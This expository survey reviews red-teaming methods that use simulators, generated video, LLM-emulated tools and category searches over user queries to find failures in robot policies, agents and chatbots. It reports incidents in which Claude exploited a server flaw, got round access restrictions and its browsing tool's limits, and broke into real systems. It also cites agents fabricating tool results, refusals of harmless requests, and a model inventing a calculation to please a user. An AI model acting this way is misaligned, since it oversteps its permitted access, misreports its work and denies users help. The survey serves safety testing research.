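Xu and colleagues' own surrogate is a world model. It predicts an episode step by step, like the video models that now serve as simulators for robots. It also predicts the agent's actions, so the search needs neither the simulator nor the real policy. It can rank 3,000 situations in about 30 seconds. Using the average of ten such models and the best search method for each task, they found 14.5 new failures in 50 proposals for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for driving. The best competing surrogates found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. More than half of the proposals were still false alarms or repeats, and DreamTest does not retrain on them either.

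### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

Engineers often already have a crude simulator and so do not need to train a surrogate. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses a crude simulator to find collisions, then adapts them to a more accurate one.

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to make a system fail. In one example, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the adversary controls the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. At each step before a collision, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the probability of what it did, and it receives an extreme penalty if the run ends without a collision. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary with the highest total reward causes the most likely collision. The car follows fixed rules, but the method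 treats it as a black box, so a learned driver could take its place.

The adversary first finds a collision in the fast simulator. It then trains in the accurate simulator, starting ten steps before the end of that run, where it has little left to learn. Whenever it causes a collision, the starting point moves back four steps, until the adversary can cause one from the beginning of the run. If the starting point has to move back five times in a row without a collision, the program rejects the candidate as spurious. Many spurious candidates fail near the end of the run, where each attempt is short, so rejecting them takes little computation.

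Koren and colleagues tried four differences between the simulators. The last two columns give the number of steps in the accurate simulator before the first collision.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Steps in the cheap simulator | Accurate simulator, direct search | Accurate simulator, starting from the cheap collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 15,230 |
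| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 2,840 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 2,750 |
| No simulation of laser-based perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 |

In the first three cases, the adversary also kept what it had learned in the fast simulator. This usually helped, but in some other trials it prevented the adversary from finding any collision, and starting with an untrained adversary worked better. In a further test with Nvidia's DriveSim, the method needed 4,060 steps of accurate simulation, which took 10 hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

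Unlike CEGAR, the method leaves the fast simulator unchanged after a false alarm and looks for a real failure close to the false one. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the search against failures with no counterpart in the fast simulator, so they warn against using the method to estimate how often a system fails.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many failures a fast simulator misses. Its program learns to predict whether a fast driving simulator will agree with an accurate one in a given situation, and uses the fast one only when agreement seems likely. In tests on two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the accurate simulator alone in the same amount of time. Most of this gain cannot come from the predictor, because the program found only 17 to 22% more failures than random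 choice between the simulators.

When the simulators disagreed, the fast one more often missed a failure than reported a false one. Sorokin and colleagues also took a sample of the situations that had passed in the fast simulator during the search and reran them in the accurate one. In an emergency-braking task, 20% of them failed, and with FrenetiX, 16% did, even though the predictor had predicted that the simulators would agree. A red team can check any surrogate the same way, by running a random sample of the apparently safe situations on the real system.

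## Testing in generated environments: robots and tool-using agents

A surrogate can also replace only the environment. The real policy still chooses every action, and a generative model produces what the policy observes next. For a robot, the model generates the next camera images. For a language-model agent that uses tools, it writes the replies from services such as an email server or a bank. Testers don't have to model the environment in equations, and they can add a new hazard by describing it in a sentence.

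Vinzent and colleagues separated false alarms caused by the environment from those caused by the policy. When the test runs the real policy, only false alarms caused by the environment remain. The starting scene can hardly be wrong, because the tester chooses it, and even a strange scene is a fair test if someone could set it up in reality. But the generated responses can be wrong, as when a cup passes through a table or an emulated server carries out a request that the real one would refuse.

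### Adding hazards to a robot's camera image

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's policies for a two-armed tabletop robot. Each policy receives camera images and a written instruction, and plans one second of movement at a time. The simulator is Veo 2, a video generator that the team trained further on recordings of robots. It uses the current images and the poses the policy has chosen to generate the images that would follow. The policy then plans its next movements from these images, and the process repeats for eight seconds.

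A safety test proceeds as follows:

1. The team generates pairs of an instruction and a scene. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, discards unsuitable pairs.
2. An image editor adds the hazard to a picture from the robot's overhead camera.
3. Another version of Veo generates matching pictures for the other three cameras.
4. The policy runs in the generated video, and people judge the result.

A pair of an image and an instruction is suitable if the scene contains a hazard, the safe action depends on both, and something is ambiguous. "Pick up the bottle" is ambiguous when there are several bottles and one is dangerous. The team left out plainly dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter could reject them without running the policy.

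The paper describes two unsafe behaviours in detail. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. Choromanski and colleagues rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way, so these failures are genuine. But the paper does not report how many scenes the team tested or how many failures it tried to reproduce, so we cannot estimate how common false alarms are from two successful replays.

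There must be some false alarms, because the generated video contains errors. In one example, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Contact with small objects is especially hard to generate. Because of the eight-second limit, the tests also miss hazards that develop slowly, such as a piece of plastic melting on a stove.

### Agreement between generated and real trials

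Choromanski and colleagues checked the predictions of ordinary task performance in more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of the policy and five tasks. They also edited the scenes to include a different background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then recreated those scenes on real tables.

For the version that did best in ordinary scenes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates under these changes was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. To measure whether the predictions also ranked the changes correctly, the team used the mean maximum rank violation. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of item i, this is

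MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wrong(i, j),

where wrong(i, j) is 1 if the prediction puts i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0, and the predictions scored 0.06.

A made-up example shows how much error these measures tolerate:

| | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 70% | 40% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Policy 3 | 30% | 20% |

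The prediction reverses the order of the first two policies, whose real rates differ by 0.1. Each of them contributes 0.1 to the MMRV and the third contributes 0, so the mean is about 0.07. The correlation is 0.84. Both the MMRV and the correlation are close to those in the Veo study, although the prediction for the first policy is 30 percentage points too low.

Veo's predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones, in both ordinary and edited scenes. This bias matters little to a developer choosing the better of two policies. But a red team needs to know whether a particular failure is real, and even matching success rates would not show that, because the predicted and real failures could occur in different scenes. If errors in the video caused the low predictions, many of the predicted failures were false alarms. The study does not report how predicted rates of unsafe behaviour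 compare with real ones.

The videos can still show why a policy fails, which a success rate alone does not. When the instruction named an unfamiliar object, the robot often reached for a familiar one instead. In one case it reached for a banana when told to pick up a pink brush.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) found even closer agreement. They ran eight publicly available policies in generated video and compared the results with RoboArena, a ranking based on trials with real robots. They generated 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each, starting from the first images of the real trials. The correlation with the real results was 0.989 for scores and 0.970 for rankings. The comparison took about 100 hours on one type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Agreement improved with the number of trials, as expected of an average over hundreds of rollouts, but this does not show that any single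 rollout is accurate.

Errors build up in longer videos because each new image depends on earlier generated ones. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained the video model partly on its own output, so that it learned to continue from flawed images. They also adjusted the scoring. A vision-language model gives each rollout 0 to 5 points for progress on the task. It checks for video errors in the wrist camera's view, where they are most visible, and judges progress from two fixed cameras. If an object vanishes after the robot has picked it up, the policy keeps the points for picking it up. With pass-or-fail scoring, the rank correlation fell to 0.922.

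This scoring rule reduces the effect of false alarms without requiring a real trial, but it depends on an automatic judge, which can make mistakes. It also does not help with missed failures, where the video shows a success that would not happen in reality.

Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to place the robot in mine tunnels, spacecraft and disaster sites. Scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena ranking. But no real robot was tested in those places, so the result shows only that the ranking hardly changed when the background did. The correlation would be just as high if the video model had failed to reproduce what makes a mine difficult for a robot.

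### Predicting failures from a single image

Generating a whole rollout may be unnecessary. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) edits only the first image of an episode and measures how much it differs from the policy's training images. A neural policy converts each image into a list of numbers before it chooses an action. The method compares the edited image's list with the most similar lists from training images, and flags the image as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold.

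The threshold comes from the policy's known success rate. The two policies in the study succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so the threshold is set to make about 35% of ordinary images anomalies. The predicted success rate under a change is then

1 − (anomalous edited images / all edited images).

If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue lighting are anomalies, the method predicts a success rate of 20%.

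Majumdar and colleagues tested twelve changes in more than 500 real trials. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. They consider this roughly the noise to expect from about 20 real trials per change. By a simple calculation, however, chance would produce an average error of at most about 0.1, so the predictions for the second policy probably contain some error beyond noise.

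The predictions were still good enough to find weaknesses that a person might not guess. Changing the table height by a few centimetres reduced one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that table height would matter much more.

The method can't detect changes that are invisible in the image, such as a heavier object. The image editor also makes mistakes, such as changing the lighting without changing the shadows. Because the policy never acts, the method produces no candidate failure that someone could replay. A red team can use it to choose which conditions to test, but not to predict what the robot will do in them.

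### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still contribute to an accurate estimate if a tester measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated environments and repeat a random selection of them with a real robot. Let fᵢ be the simulated score in environment i and yᵢ the real score. With n environments tested both ways and N tested only in simulation, the estimate of the policy's average real score is

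(average of fᵢ over all n + N environments) + (average of yᵢ − fᵢ over the n paired ones).

Suppose the average simulated score over 1,000 environments is 0.50. The tester also runs the real robot in 60 of those environments, where it averages 0.60 and the simulator averaged 0.52. The simulated scores were too low by 0.08 on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.58. The method also gives a range that contains the true average with a chosen probability, such as 90%. That probability holds however inaccurate the simulator is, but a less accurate simulator makes the range wider.

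Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator, but the calculation works the same way for generated video. In two of their experiments, the correlations between paired scores were 0.72 and 0.59. With 60 paired trials, the method needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone to get an equally narrow range. In a third experiment, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator did not help.

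The simulator helps only if the differences yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real scores. When real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them. These correlations compare individual objects and starting positions, which is a much harder test than comparing the averages of eight policies. A simulator could do well on policy averages, as Jeon and colleagues' video model did, and still predict individual scenes poorly.

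The paired environments are chosen at random, so they include some in which the simulated robot succeeded. The estimate therefore accounts for failures that the simulation missed, which it could not do if the tester repeated only the simulated failures. But 60 trials are too few to find rare failures reliably. If a policy fails in 1% of environments, there is a 55% chance that it will succeed in all 60.

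### Language models in the role of tools

For tool-using agents, the equivalent of generated video is a language model that simulates the tools. ToolEmu, published in 2023, used GPT-4 in this way and covered 311 tools in 36 toolkits, with 144 test cases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the pioneer of this approach.

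Suppose a user asks an agent to delete duplicate invoices. The agent calls a tool that lists the files in a folder. The folder doesn't exist, so the emulator generates one, perhaps with two invoices that look alike but come from different months. If the agent deletes one without opening it, the tester has found a candidate failure. Nobody had to create the files or program the tool.

According to Li, Fung and colleagues, preparing an emulation took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real sandbox, an isolated computer system where an agent can't harm anything outside it. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found were real-world risks, so nearly a third were false alarms.

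Spurious counterexamples are less clearly defined here than in CEGAR. An agent that manages files may encounter millions of folders, so an invented folder is a fair test if some user could have one like it. The emulator is wrong only when it gives a response that the real tool never would. A reviewer who knows the tool only from its description may not notice such an error.

Agents using real tools can also fail in ways that would not show up in an emulator. Li, Fung and colleagues surveyed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found consistently more unsafe behaviour in the more realistic ones than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. This would be worrying if realism were the cause, because 34 of the 40 use simplified sandboxes, while only four run real software in isolated containers and one uses live systems. However, the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, which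 may explain the difference instead.

Li, Fung and colleagues also ran twelve language models on four of the benchmarks. Agreement among the four rankings was only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a good result in one environment is a poor guide to results in the others. This does not show that any of the environments is wrong, since the benchmarks test different risks.

### Emulated tools compared with real ones

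*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that ran the same 320 tasks with simulated and real tools, using four OpenAI models. The experiment measured how often an agent fabricates tool use, meaning that it reports a result without having called the tool. Overall, the rates with simulated and real tools differed by 2.2 percentage points, within the 10-point limit the researchers had set for treating the two as equivalent. For GPT-4.1 alone, the difference was 8.8 points, with a margin of error that extended beyond the limit.

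The experiment is weaker evidence for emulation than these figures suggest. An agent that fabricates a result has received no tool output, so the quality of the emulated output can hardly matter. In 23 of the 33 pairs with different outcomes, the agent's decisions diverged before any tool responded, probably by chance. A red team would need the same comparison for failures that follow from a tool's response, such as deleting the wrong file.

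*MCP-Persona* (2026) compares the responses of simulated tools directly with those of the real ones. Its simulated tools are programs based on the observed behaviour of real tools. The test covered 14 tools from Lark, a set of office applications, with 50 recorded interactions, half of them unsuccessful. The simulated responses were about three times as similar to the real ones as those of a simulation based only on the tools' documentation. The documentation-based simulation tended to return generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. An agent could easily act differently after receiving "permission denied" than after receiving only "error".

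A language model that emulates a tool must also keep track of what the agent has already changed. If the agent deletes a file, the file should be missing from the next listing. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests this by giving a language model the current state and an action, then comparing the result it predicts with the result from an ordinary program. This test is inexpensive and needs no human judge, but it works only for environments that someone has already programmed.

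*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) avoids the memory problem by using ordinary programs to imitate Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. Each mock service keeps its data in a database, so a program can find out what an agent did by comparing the database before and after the run. The program can also restore the starting state exactly, which makes failures easy to repeat. In tests of six language models with full instructions for the services, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 7% to 33%.

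These mocks take far more work to build than an emulator that invents its responses. The five services have 198 functions, and Li, Choe and colleagues wrote 328 tests to check that the mocks behave like the originals. The benchmark also covers only those services, whereas a language model can emulate any tool that someone can describe.

### The cost of a replay on live systems

Running the agent on the real service would show whether a failure is genuine, but the agent may send an email or delete a file in the process, causing the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Model checking a chip design doesn't carry this risk, because the counterexample is replayed on the design and not on a physical chip.

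Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, when given access to real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form it should not have. Claude also got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it had to notify each agency and brief the White House. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

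In a test with more serious effects, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

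In four other incidents, a test environment meant to be closed was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude, which had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, broke into other organizations' real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for further cases, as described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found no other cases as serious.

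These incidents happened during ordinary evaluations, when nobody was trying to repeat a known failure. A replay can be safer because the tester knows which action to expect. If the candidate failure ends with the agent submitting a form, the tester can let the agent work on the real site and intercept the submission, since the attempt is enough to confirm the failure. But the agent may act differently the second time, and the unexpected action may also be harmful.

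*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes, as future work, a more gradual approach in which selected scenarios move from a simulator to test copies of real applications, and then to limited live use, where a person must approve any action with serious consequences. This resembles Koren and colleagues' move from a fast driving simulator to an accurate one. A test copy is still an abstraction of the live service, so a failure confirmed in the copy could be spurious, although this is less likely than with an emulator.

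### What happens after a false alarm

None of these projects reports a complete refinement loop, in which a false alarm leads to a correction of the generated world. They use the comparison with reality in other ways:

| Project | Stand-in for the world | Comparison with reality | What the results change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Generated video | Rebuilt scenes with a real robot | No correction reported |
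| Jeon and colleagues | Generated video | Published results of real trials | No correction reported; the scoring allows for video errors |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Edited images | Real trials under twelve changes | The policy, through further training |
| Badithela and colleagues | Physics simulator | Paired real trials | The estimate of average performance |
| ToolEmu | Text from a language model | Human reviewers | The count of valid failures |
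| Li, Choe and colleagues | Mock services | Recorded responses from real accounts | The mock services |

Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of new data under each of the three conditions that their method predicted to be worst. After training on these data, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also improved under other lighting and background colours for which they had collected no new data. This training repairs the policy, which is the eventual purpose of red-teaming, but it does not correct the image editor's inaccuracies.

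Li, Choe and colleagues came closest to refinement. They recorded requests and responses from real accounts and compared them with those of the mocks, including the format of each response and its effect on the stored data. They found and fixed 11 recurring types of programming error. Because the comparison covered the services in general and did not start from a failure that had proved false, this method can also correct errors that hide real failures. But much of the work may go into functions unrelated to any failure.

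A false alarm could help locate where a mock service needs correcting. Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder in the mock, but the real service would have refused because the agent is not the owner. A programmer can add the ownership rule to the mock, so the same false alarm cannot return, and keep the real response as a permanent test. This corrects the mock at the step where it went wrong, much as CEGAR splits the group of states where the path broke.

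If the emulator is a language model, the tester could add the real response to its instructions, but the emulator might still make the same mistake when the agent words its request differently. A video model would need further training on a recording of the real trial, and like any refitted surrogate, it might repeat the old error or make a new one elsewhere. Badithela and colleagues mention improving a simulator with real data as future work.

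Correcting a video model requires finding where its video went wrong. Jeon and colleagues used a suitable technique to compare video models. They took 256 recordings of real robots, gave each model the first images and the recorded movements, and measured how far the generated video departed from the real one. Applied to the replay of a false alarm, the same comparison would show when the generated video diverges from the real one. The comparison needs the recorded movements because a policy that runs again might move differently, and the tester could not tell whether the policy or the video model had caused the difference.

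## Searching over categories of user queries

A chatbot's environment is mostly what people type, and a tester can type anything, so the real model can be tested without simulating its environment. But there are far too many possible queries to try them all. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore simplifies the inputs by searching over categories, which are descriptions such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." A category stands for every query that fits it, and each of its sentences is called an attribute. ATLAS also used a language model to group text, but it grouped an agent's behavior rather than a model's inputs.

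The aim of searching over categories is to find failures that are rare but will still happen to ordinary users. A fixed set of test queries is tiny compared with the traffic of a deployed model, so it misses most of these failures. Programs that optimize the wording of a single query find more, but hardly any user will type that exact wording. If many different queries in a category lead to failures, a new query in that category may well do so too.

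Here, the assistant fails if it breaks one of 12 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude. For example, it should not be sexist, support illegal behaviour or imply that it has a life history.

### Generating and scoring queries

The method produces test queries with two language models: a category generator, which writes categories, and a query generator, which writes queries that fit a given category. Both learned from 1.4 million opening messages, most of them from public chat logs. Another language model described each message by ten attributes covering its content, tone and format. A program then created four categories per message, each combining one to four of these attributes. The generators therefore tend to produce categories and queries like those of real users.

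A third model, the violation scorer, reads a query and the response to it and returns a number r, which is higher for worse violations. There is a separate scorer for each principle. Each learned from pairs of examples in which GPT-4.1-Mini had judged which one broke the principle more. The scorer's numbers are meant to predict these judgements, so that the probability of the first example being judged worse is

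1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 0 does not separate good responses from bad ones, and scores for different principles are not comparable.

The fourth model is a filter that estimates how openly a query asks for bad behaviour. If a query asks too openly, the program gives it the lowest possible score, whatever the response. Without the filter, the search often finds cases where users ask for something bad and get it.

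To score a category c, the query generator writes k queries x₁, …, xₖ, the tested model answers each with a response yᵢ, and the program takes the average:

R(c) = (1/k) × Σᵢ r(xᵢ, yᵢ).

In the experiments, k was 16.

### Two ways to find bad categories

Category-level reinforcement learning trains the category generator to write categories with high scores. In each round, the generator writes eight pairs of categories. If the two categories in a pair score 6 and 2, the training step makes the first more likely and the second less likely, each in proportion to the difference of 4. During training, a category's score is the highest of its query scores rather than their average. Rahn and colleagues found that using the highest score gave the final categories better averages.

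The query generator does not change during training, so the search can't become a search for one perfectly tuned prompt, but it can come closer to one. As training went on, categories gained attributes, some ended up with more than ten, and their queries became more alike.

The second algorithm, query-category iteration, trains nothing. It keeps a pool of the five worst query-response pairs found so far:

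1. The program samples 240 random categories, tries one query from each, and puts the five with the highest scores in the pool.
2. A language model reads the pool and writes five attributes that the queries have in common. Together they form a new category.
3. The program tries 240 more queries. Forty come from random categories. The others come from categories that use one, two, three, four or all five of the new attributes, with 40 queries for each number.
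4. It keeps the five highest-scoring pairs, old or new, and returns to the second step.

The third step helps identify which attributes matter. Suppose the category specifies that the query is in Russian, but English queries with the other attributes score just as high. Some of those English queries will enter the pool, so the next description will probably not mention Russian. Each search soon settles near where it started, so Rahn and colleagues ran 15 in parallel and took the best category overall.

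### Gains over random sampling

The baseline for comparison draws random categories from the untrained generator and keeps the best one. In a summary of the work, Rahn and colleagues liken this to simulating a deployment. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the tested model, and they ran each method three times. The comparison covered all 12 principles on Llama-3.1-8B and four of them on three other models. These are the average scores of the best category for GPT-4.1-Mini:

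| Principle | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats to humanity or advocacy of AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal behaviour | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No abuse of the user | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

On Llama, reinforcement learning beat random sampling by 3.4 to 10.2 points, depending on the principle, and query-category iteration beat it by 2.2 to 9.0. If two responses differ by even 2.2 points, the higher-scoring one has a 90% probability of being judged worse. Reinforcement learning beat iteration on 11 of the 12 principles, but iteration improved faster with few queries.

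These gains provide little evidence about innocent-looking queries, because Rahn and colleagues switched the filter off for the comparison. In the best abuse category that reinforcement learning found for GPT-4.1-Mini, the user swears in Spanish and tells the assistant to be rude and aggressive. In the best one from iteration, the user asks for harsh insults in the style of posts on the forum 4chan. A model that complies breaks the principle, but it gives the user what they asked for. Rahn and colleagues also used the same scorer to guide the search and to measure its success, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

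### Paris and the Spring Festival

With the filter on, the search found surprising failures in all seven models Rahn and colleagues examined, including three versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested forging vehicle titles and staging accidents when asked for short lists of "grey market" (unofficial but legal) car businesses. Llama predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology.

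A score does not show how often a failure happens, so for two categories Rahn and colleagues described the bad behaviour in a sentence and had GPT-4.1-Mini check each response for it. The first category is Russian queries that ask for a set number of disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku presented migrants as a problem in 29.2% of its responses. Rahn and colleagues then replaced one attribute at a time, for example Russian with French or Paris with Rome, and all 20 replacements lowered the rate.

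The second category consists of requests, written in Chinese, for a casual essay of a given length about the Spring Festival. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote about its childhood and its mother's holiday preparations. The paper plots the failure rate for this category but does not give the figure. The rate fell as Rahn and colleagues removed attributes, and the topic and the casual style mattered most. This behavior may not be a failure, because someone who asks for a casual holiday essay may want it in the first person, and an account of a narrator's childhood is not necessarily a claim about the assistant.

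How much harm a category does also depends on how many users send such queries. Out of N queries, the expected number of failures is

N × p(c) × v(c),

where p(c) is the share of queries that fall into the category and v(c) is its failure rate. If one query in a million fitted the Paris description, a billion queries would produce about 292 of these responses. The search ranks categories by score and does not take p(c) into account. Adding an attribute may raise the failure rate, but it also shrinks the category. A category with half the failure rate and ten times the traffic would cause five times as many failures, so a developer may prefer the less extreme result.

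### Categories compared with CEGAR's groups

Rahn and colleagues describe gradually adding attributes as "a process of refinement", which resembles CEGAR, although they do not mention it. An attribute works like a predicate, and a category contains all queries that satisfy several predicates at once. Adding an attribute narrows the category, and dropping one widens it.

Checking a candidate failure is simpler than in CEGAR because each candidate is a response from the real model, rather than an abstract path that the model might be unable to follow. A candidate can still be a false alarm if the scorer misjudged the response, but a second review may catch the error.

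The description can also be wrong. Unlike a predicate, it is open to interpretation, and the query generator sometimes produces queries that fit it only loosely. One category concerns social attitudes of the early 20th century, but two of the three queries the paper lists for it are about the 1950s. The failures in that category are real, but they do not all fit the description.

A larger difference is how the two methods judge a group. CEGAR continues to treat a whole group as possibly unsafe if it contains even one dangerous state. A category's score is an average, which can hide a rare severe failure. If one query in 1,000 causes such a failure, a sample of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of including one. Even when the sample includes one, the average may stay low. With 15 harmless responses at −2 and one harmful response at 10, the category scores −1.25 and ranks below one in which every response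 scores 0. Using the highest score, as reinforcement learning does during training, is closer to CEGAR's rule, but it can't help if the sample misses the failure.

CEGAR splits a group to remove a false alarm, whereas the category search changes its categories to find high scores. CEGAR keeps both parts of a split, so its groups always cover every state. When the category search adds an attribute to a category, it does not keep a second category for the queries that lack it, so the categories it has tried are not guaranteed to cover all possible queries. Some kinds of query are also unlikely to come up. For instance, the generators learned only from opening messages, so the search does not reach failures that develop over a long conversation.

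### SURF and the training data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) presents SURF, a simpler search tool based on the same idea. SURF looks for behaviour that is appropriate in some contexts but appears in the wrong one. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Contradicting a user is often useful, but here something in the phrasing seems to have triggered it.

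The tester describes the unwanted behaviour in words. In each round, SURF typically creates 360 queries, each from up to five attributes, and a language model scores the responses from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the highest-scoring queries and gives each attribute a the weight

w(a) = sum of the scores of all kept queries that used a.

The next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights. Suppose the kept queries score 90, 80 and 40. An attribute found in only the first two has a weight of 170, and one found in only the third has a weight of 40, so SURF draws the first attribute about four times as often. An attribute in none of the kept queries has a weight of zero, so the formula never draws it again. Query-category iteration avoids this by trying some random categories in every round. SURF instead runs about 15 separate searches, which reach different results.

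Murray and colleagues then counted how many of the 75 final results for each model and behaviour were violations. For refusals of harmless requests, the share was 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. For unnecessary mathematics, no model exceeded 24%. These figures show how easily the search found failures, not how often users encounter them.

The failures did not depend on exact wording. In each of nine experiments, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 queries, reworded each in 20 ways and collected 100 responses to every version. Except in the search for unnecessary mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than for the original wording.

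A second tool, TURF, looks for the cause in the model's training data. It finds training responses that resemble the bad response and counts the most common attributes of the queries paired with them. Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, which sometimes answered formally worded questions with computer code. The formal word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single set of coding exercises.

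In another failure, Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because about 250 training examples reject false claims about inventions in the same format. Retraining the model after removing such examples, or after adding examples that accept true claims, made the error less frequent. Retraining provides stronger evidence about the trigger than changing attributes in a query does.

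A later audit used SURF to test Claude models against 55 rules from Anthropic's constitution. Most of the violations it found were invented facts or figures. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly calculated a monthly deposit of $132.42, then made up an adjustment to reach the $154.47 that the user had demanded. To save money, the auditors searched for violations of many rules at once. SURF then concentrated on the rules that were easiest to break, so the audit provides much less evidence about the others.

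## Telling real failures from spurious ones

Clarke and colleagues' program checks by calculation whether a candidate failure is real, and the result is conclusive. Few learned policies can be checked this way. Most need a simulation, a physical trial or someone's judgement, which usually take more resources and give less certain results.

| Check | Used for | Cost of one check | Remaining doubt |
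|---|---|---|---|
| Exact evaluation | Collision-avoidance networks | One forward pass | Rounding near the limit |
| Solver call and a run of the policy | Planning policies | Small for one path, large for sets of thousands of paths | The failure may be real from another starting state |
| Replay in software | Learned automata, slow simulators | One run, which takes 84 minutes for a day in the satellite model | Chance, and differences between the software and reality |
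| Replay in reality | Robots, agents on live services | Props, staff and robot time, or the risk of real harm | Chance |
| Automatic judge | Chatbot queries, generated video | One call to a language model | The judge's mistakes |
| Human judgement | ToolEmu, generated robot scenes | A reviewer's time for every case | Disagreement between reviewers |

Vinzent and colleagues sort false alarms by whether they come from the environment, the policy or a combination of paths. Outside verification, a false alarm can also occur because the input could never arise or makes the requirement meaningless, or because the judge is wrong.

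### Inputs that no system could handle

No autopilot can pass a test that holds an aircraft's nose down and requires it to climb. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) calls such failures spurious. Unlike spurious counterexamples in CEGAR, these failures do occur in the concrete system, but the test is at fault because it breaks an assumption about how people will use the system. These assumptions are often unwritten, so Jodat and colleagues try to learn them from the failures.

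1. The program runs the system on random inputs and scores how close each run came to failing.
2. It trains several surrogates to predict this score and uses whichever is currently the most accurate. If a prediction is so clear that the surrogate's usual error could not change the verdict, the program accepts it. Otherwise it runs the real system and retrains the surrogates.
3. A learning algorithm turns the results into if-then rules. The program keeps the rules whose matching tests all failed, and an SMT solver removes any that another rule already implies.
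4. A person compares the remaining rules with what is known about the system.

One test case was an autopilot that must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. The program learned the rule that the autopilot always fails if, for the first 300 seconds, the pitch control stays at −28 or lower and the throttle at 0.1 or lower. According to the aircraft's handbook, climbing requires a high throttle and a nose that does not point down, so the rule describes an invalid test. Of the 56 autopilot rules, 47 could be confirmed from the handbook in this way.

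The other case was a program that divides a network's capacity among eight classes of traffic. An engineer with more than 25 years of experience confirmed all seven rules. One rule was that quality becomes unacceptable once three of the classes together exceed 75% of their combined maximum. He said he could not have come up with this rule from his own tests and knowledge.

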